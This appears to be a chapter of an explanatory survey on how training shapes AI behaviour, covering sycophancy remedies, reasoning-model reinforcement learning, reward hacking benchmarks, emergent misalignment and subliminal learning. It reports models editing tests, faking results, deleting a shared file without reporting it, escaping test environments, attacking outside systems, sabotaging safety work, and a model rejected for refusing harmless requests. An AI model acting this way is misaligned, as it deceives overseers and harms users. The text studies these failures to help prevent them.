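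AI systems have since searched for better methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose and test ways of training Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed on three tests, and combined the results with a geometric mean, which punishes a method that neglects any of them. They also repeated the search with limits on the kind of training. These are the best results, in per cent of the distance closed:

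| Training allowed | All three tests combined | Biased feedback | Moral judgments of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

The most successful method steered the model's internal signals away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the steered version. Changing the training objective helped, but giving supervised fine-tuning more freedom in choosing examples didn't. Each row comes from a single search, so small differences mean little.

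Even the best method left most of the problem in place. The combined score implies that it closed only about 8 per cent of the gap on the third test, in which the user suggests an answer to a factual question. In this model, excessive praise was evidently much easier to remove than deference to a suggested answer.

The remedies can also make a model less useful. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, including sycophancy, and for each one the chosen method lowered the score for following exact instructions, though never by a statistically significant amount. In a larger experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best version that passed all the checks closed 16.7 per cent of the distance on sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions. Another version closed 64.5 per cent, but the researchers rejected it because it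 refused more harmless requests.

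## Reasoning models that cheat on their tests

User ratings can reward flattery, but a program that compares an answer with the correct one does not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn from such checks alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on problems in mathematics, programming and logic without giving it any solutions to imitate. Programs scored the answers and the code, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right markers, but no part of the reward depended on how it reasoned.

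On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. In the middle of one solution, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the start of the problem. The team had not directly rewarded length or reconsideration, but attempts with these features were presumably right more often, so training reinforced them.

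This model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at conversation. For the released model, R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and training on preferences. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but R1 still scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME.

### How the algorithm scores attempts

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several attempts at each problem, 16 in this case. The check gives every attempt a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with those of the other attempts:

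advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that prevent sudden large changes. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

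The check scores only the result, so the advantage applies to every token of an attempt. Suppose the task is to write a program. One attempt alters the test so that it accepts anything, and the other three are honest but contain bugs. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model learns to alter the test, and its honest attempts become less likely. This is reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

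The formula also implies that cheating is reinforced most strongly on hard problems. If half of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1, and a cheat gains no more than an honest solution. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87. When the model can't yet solve a problem honestly, that one success will be a cheat that the check accepted. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts, so a cheat tried once in 10,000 attempts would have come up about 530 times.

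### New abilities or better odds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

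A simple example shows how this can happen. A base model solves one problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and another in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 60 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

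Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue's team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 questions, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The base models also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. The team concluded that the training makes a base model's good attempts more frequent but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend what a model could solve.

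This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, and the group formula gives a reason for it. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a success in only 1.6 per cent of groups. Similarly, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They note that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

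*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, the model succeeds 36 per cent of the time on a problem the base model almost never solved.

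The results of Yue's team are good evidence about the training they examined, although their main mathematics tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence of a permanent limit, and the team suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the results. Research has since turned to how the stages of training combine. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines this question. The dispute matters less than it seems to for most users, because they ask a question once, not 256 times. If an ability is something a model does reliably, then training that raises its score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent gives it a new ability, even if the base model could occasionally solve the same problems.

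The dispute also bears on cheating, since training can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. Finished models do try them.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating is hard to count when honest work can pass the same test. To avoid this problem, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the specification implied an answer of 2, but the altered test expected 3. The instructions told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test. Any model that passed had therefore broken the instructions in some way.

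When the team changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained problems and 76 per cent of the tasks from larger software projects. Some of those passes might have been mistakes, since a model working on a large project could misread the specification and follow the test. In a second version of the tasks, two tests required different results from the same code, so such a mistake could not explain a pass. GPT-5 still passed 54 per cent of the larger-project tasks in this version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent.

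Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the expected result. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, two models built on the same base. The tasks were realistic jobs with several steps, such as searching logs or training a small model, and could always be solved honestly. V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5). In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it looked only for three performance figures and a model file.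 R1-Zero then made up the figures and handed in an empty file.

The two models differ in more than one respect, as Thaman acknowledges. V3's post-training centred on supervised examples but also included some reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had no supervised examples, so part of the gap may come from R1-Zero never having learned how an assistant should behave. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o had a cheating rate of 0.9 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for o3, which was trained much more heavily to reason. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, had no recorded cheats on the standard tasks.

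Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more on them. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8 per cent. The group formula would lead one to expect this increase, but the test measured finished models and can't show what their training had rewarded. The increase also means that the absence of cheating on easy tasks is a poor guide to behaviour on hard ones.

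### The spread among models in 2026

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
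| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Gray Swan counts other behaviour besides tampering with a scorer, so its rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The margins of error are also wide, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of neighbouring models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

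Developers now commonly train such agents with reinforcement learning, yet the agents' cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly 80, and by a factor of almost eight between two Google models. A high rate is therefore not inherent in the method. The tracker can't show what the developers whose models cheat less did differently. They may have used checks that were harder to fool, or trained their models afterwards to stop cheating. A stronger model may also cheat less often because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

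Ability alone is unlikely to explain why some models cheat more than others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where each task has rules about what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not try more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the cheating rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

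Models that are equally good at finding ways to cheat can differ widely in how often they cheat without being asked. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models on examples of cheating and then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for cheats, both models found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent.

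No training method in these tests ruled out cheating. Whenever a check is imperfect, a model can be rewarded for passing it without doing the work, and even a rare cheat can be serious. When a configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Cheating that a model learns in training can also spread to other kinds of behaviour.

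### Better checks

The most direct remedy is to make cheating fail. Thaman protected the files and programs that did the grading, verified each step, and limited what the agent could read. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent on average, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. This is one of the easiest remedies in any of the cases so far. The precautions changed only the test, not the models, but using them during training should also keep a model from learning those cheats, because failed cheats would earn no reward.

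Some precautions against cheating also hinder honest work. When Zhong's team hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer learn from failed tests. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their scores on those tasks, though models could still write code tailored to the tests.

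Developers can also look for cheats after the fact. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and that extra tests the agent had never seen added little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, focus instead on prevention. They turned eight flaws that recur in past incidents into a checklist for benchmark designers. Thaman expects such efforts to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler cheats.

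Writing and many other tasks have no reliable automatic check, so developers use reward models that predict human preferences, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. For this reason, Guo and colleagues didn't use such reward models when training R1 on mathematics and code. In the last stage of training, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. Limiting these steps reduces reward hacking, but it also limits how much a model can learn about writing from preference rewards.

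### Penalties and instructions

A developer who can detect some cheats could punish them during training. If a successful cheat earns 1 point when the detector misses it and loses L points when the detector catches it, its average reward is

1 − d × (1 + L)

where d is the share of cheats caught. An honest failure earns 0, so cheating still pays unless d is greater than 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the detector has to catch more than half of all cheats. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, language models that looked for cheating caught 86 to 89 per cent of it in short programs but only 42 to 65 per cent in larger projects. At 42 per cent, a cheat would still earn 0.16 points on average.

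Raising the penalty to 3 points lowers the required detection rate to 25 per cent, but it makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags one honest solution in ten, the average reward for honest success falls from 1 to 0.6, and a model may learn to avoid unusual but legitimate solutions. Cheats that the detector misses still earn the full reward, so training would favour them over those the detector catches.

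These are calculations, and the nearest experimental evidence concerns rejection without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let teams of agents see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 34 per cent of those that saw an AI reviewer reject it. Some may still have cheated because the rejected work showed them how. A penalty in training might work better because it changes the model's parameters, which a rejection notice in the prompt does not.

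Clearer instructions take little effort and can greatly reduce cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. But o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strict prompt, and on the larger projects the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. An instruction may also fail against cheats that its writer did not foresee. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) set out to test this by planting detectable cheats in tasks and varying how much the prompt revealed about them.

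Another option is to give the model an acceptable way to fail. When the reward is either 1 or 0, a model that reports that a task is impossible gets no more reward than one that submits broken code, just as a model that answers "I don't know" gets no more than one that gives the wrong birthday. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help. On the larger projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The models also did slightly worse on the original tasks.

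## Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025, researchers reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The answers never mentioned the flaws. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. It also started giving hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it wrote that AI should rule over humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who had only mentioned being bored.

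Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, where they call the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want, and here the term covers malicious, unethical or dangerous answers. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and also for coherence so that nonsense would not count as misaligned. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions.

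More capable models were affected more. The rate of misbehaviour on the selected questions was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley's team also planted the misbehaviour as a backdoor, so that it appeared only with a certain trigger.

### What the controls rule out

Betley's team trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none of them misbehaved in a similar way.

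One comparison model learned from secure answers to programming requests and did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Another learned from the same insecure code as the misbehaving model, but the user had asked for that code, for instance to teach a class about security. It did not show the effect either, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter whether the assistant is doing what the user wants or passing a hidden flaw to someone who trusts it.

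The third model learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer such answers, though it usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from the loss of refusals that a little fine-tuning can cause.

Post-training isn't necessary for the effect. The team fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code and found even more misaligned answers than in the post-trained version. The comparison is rough. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web application, where it is hard to tell a malicious answer from a merely insecure one.

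Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the main experiment on four models. These are the average alignment scores, where 100 is best:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

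Fine-tuning on secure code did not harm the GPT models, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models, so part of the Qwen models' decline probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

### A shift towards another kind of speaker

The most popular explanation starts with pretraining, when the model learns from text with many kinds of authors and characters, including experts, salespeople, comedians and villains. A model predicts a passage better if it can work out what kind of person is speaking, so it learns to represent many kinds, and researchers call these representations personas. On this view, post-training makes one persona, the helpful assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on insecure code then shifts the model towards a persona that would write such code, and the model takes on the rest of that persona's behaviour too.

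Bayes' rule shows why the controls would turn out as they did:

P(speaker | answers) ∝ P(answers | speaker) × P(speaker)

Suppose a helpful speaker leaves an undisclosed flaw in 5 per cent of programs and a malicious one in 50 per cent. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious by 10. Even if those odds start at a million to one against, six flawed programs make them even. Secure programs lower the odds. If the user asks for a flaw, both speakers would supply it, so the odds stay the same. Training adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't apply this formula, but a model that lowers its loss by changing its assumptions about the speaker would move in the same direction.

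OpenAI looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects also made the model misbehave broadly, and that subtle errors did so slightly more than obvious ones. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals down into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. From about 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning and tested what happened when they artificially strengthened each one.

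The feature with the greatest influence responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the first feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for writing insecure code, and its reasoning sometimes described it as playing a "bad boy" persona.

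If personas come from pretraining, they should be present in a base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a malicious character and of a harmless one, then subtracted the average internal signals for the harmless character from those for the malicious one. They could then make the model's text more malicious by adding the resulting direction to its signals.

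This direction worked after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also affected the finished assistant, so post-training had not erased them. Preference training weakened them most. Other traits developed at different times, and the direction for humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining. The main results held for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that most of its early directions for malice had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning on insecure code uses these directions.

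In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would avoid emergent misalignment.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs a persona that the model already has. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf introduced the same text as the words of either a reckless or a careful speaker and recorded the difference in the model's signals. Removing the resulting directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.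 But blocking these directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to teach that behaviour without the broader misalignment. The model had already gone through post-training, so the result can't show where the directions came from.

### The same generalization makes an assistant

Developers depend on this kind of generalization, seen in LIMA's results from 1,000 examples and in InstructGPT's answers in other languages. The persona explanation accounts for this too. A few thousand helpful answers are evidence of a helpful speaker, and the model can already predict fairly well how such a speaker would handle other requests.

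Helpful examples can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that misbehaved after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Using a similar number of examples of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, although the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

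Recovery may not always be so easy. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough for the model to recover, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared. The OpenAI team used different data, so this doesn't refute its result, but it is a reason to check for such differences.

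A developer could prevent the spread by stopping models from generalizing so broadly, but would then need examples of good behaviour for far more situations. Keeping harmful examples out of the data is more practical. In OpenAI's tests, a dataset could contain many of them before the model visibly misbehaved. Insecure code had a mild effect when it made up 75 per cent of the examples, and wrong health advice had one at 25 per cent. The feature for morally questionable characters became more active at only 5 per cent, so monitoring it could provide an early warning.

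### Other explanations

A simpler account, without personas, is that fine-tuning changes whichever parameters help the model write insecure code, and some of those parameters also affect unrelated answers. Nadaf found evidence for both accounts. The first update from insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update from the same code presented as teaching material, as the persona account predicts. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push the two updates shared, and an update from harmless chat pushed even harder, so most of the early push evidently has little to do with malice.

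A later result fits the persona account better. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, and the model misbehaved more than the subjects' separate effects could explain. Someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on one.

Another explanation is that training may favour broad misbehaviour because it fits the data better than narrow misbehaviour does. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises research in which a model that misbehaves in general consistently reached a lower loss on narrow harmful data than one that misbehaves only on that subject. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made malicious character could be the easiest way to lower the loss.

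Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They asked models to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times over. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. A measure of how consistent the answers were from one attempt to the next also fell, on average by 75 per cent with insecure code and 60 per cent with secure code, so most of the damage came from fine-tuning in general. The models did not measurably lose general knowledge.

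Testing the role of pretraining directly requires control over all the training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes such a test with small models and artificial tasks. When a task was hard, misbehaviour spread further if the model had seen more of the task's misaligned version in pretraining, but this made little difference for easy tasks.

### Results that have not held up

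Many researchers have reproduced the basic effect, but some of the findings around it are less secure.

The most important conflicting result involves the teaching control, which is the main evidence that intent matters. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time when the same code was presented as teaching material. These rates are low and the model is much weaker than GPT-4o, so the original result may still be right for larger models. The effect also depends on the kind of model. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code produced it in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only in versions specialized for programming.

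An earlier study had reported a sudden internal change when a model became misaligned. Rao's team saw a similar change in one phase of training but not in later ones, and these internal changes did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological text. A rate of about 5 per cent after harmful training may therefore reflect little more than the general degradation that unusual data causes. The rates of 20 and 50 per cent for the GPT models are harder to explain this way,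 especially as secure code had no such effect on them.

Judges can also wrongly label answers as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model trained on fiction that answered serious questions with stories, which the usual method graded as misaligned. In a reply, Betley argued that such errors matter less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models. Even an accurate average can hide differences between models and between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread unevenly across questions. A model's internal signals before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

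### When cheating spreads

Developers don't normally train models on insecure code, but they do sometimes reward cheating by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of what can result. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. These tasks came from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

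The model learned to cheat. It also became deceptive and sabotaged work on AI safety, though the training had never rewarded either behaviour. After ordinary safety training, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the model behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have thought the problem was solved.

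Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed reduced the spread. The persona account predicts both this and the result of the teaching control, because cheating with permission is little evidence of a speaker's character. Training a model on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the spread. Strict prompts against cheating increased the spread, as The Decoder's headline indicates. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, clear prohibitions reduced cheating in some finished models. During training, though, a model that cheats despite a prohibition is rewarded for disobeying as well as for cheating.

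Permission to cheat doesn't make the tests harder to fool, so developers still need better checks to prevent the cheating itself. It's also uncertain how much other misbehaviour cheating normally leads to. When OpenAI trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, the model gave no misaligned answers on the company's main test, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. By contrast, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites a 2025 study in which training models to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, led to misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

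### Training text about AI

A model acting as an AI assistant may also draw on the text about AI in its training data, and much of that text describes machines that deceive or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to measure this influence. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

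The researchers then described situations to each base model and had it choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. They had written the artificial documents to match some of the situations but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, in per cent:

| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
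| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and it also worked in situations the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other situations.

The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Average scores on ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, possibly because a model that represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it.

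The models were small and chose between two written options, and the team trained each version only once. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In all these cases, a reader could see how the training text might suggest a certain character. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filter out anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

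The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce, and these changes seem to pass the trait to the student, even though the lists contain no message about cats that a person could read. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the digits where the two models' predictions differ. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the meaning of the examples seems to matter.

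One of Betley's experiments may combine both routes. The team told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of the results without the instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, particularly when questions were formatted like the training data. Many sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which could suggest a malicious author. But GPT-4o both generated the data and was trained on it, as in many subliminal learning experiments, so some of the effect may have come from patterns that no reader would notice.

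Subliminal learning is much more fragile than the first reports suggested. Nief's team mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in about 13 per cent with no system prompt. The baseline was 8.9 per cent. The team found no effect in Llama 3.1.
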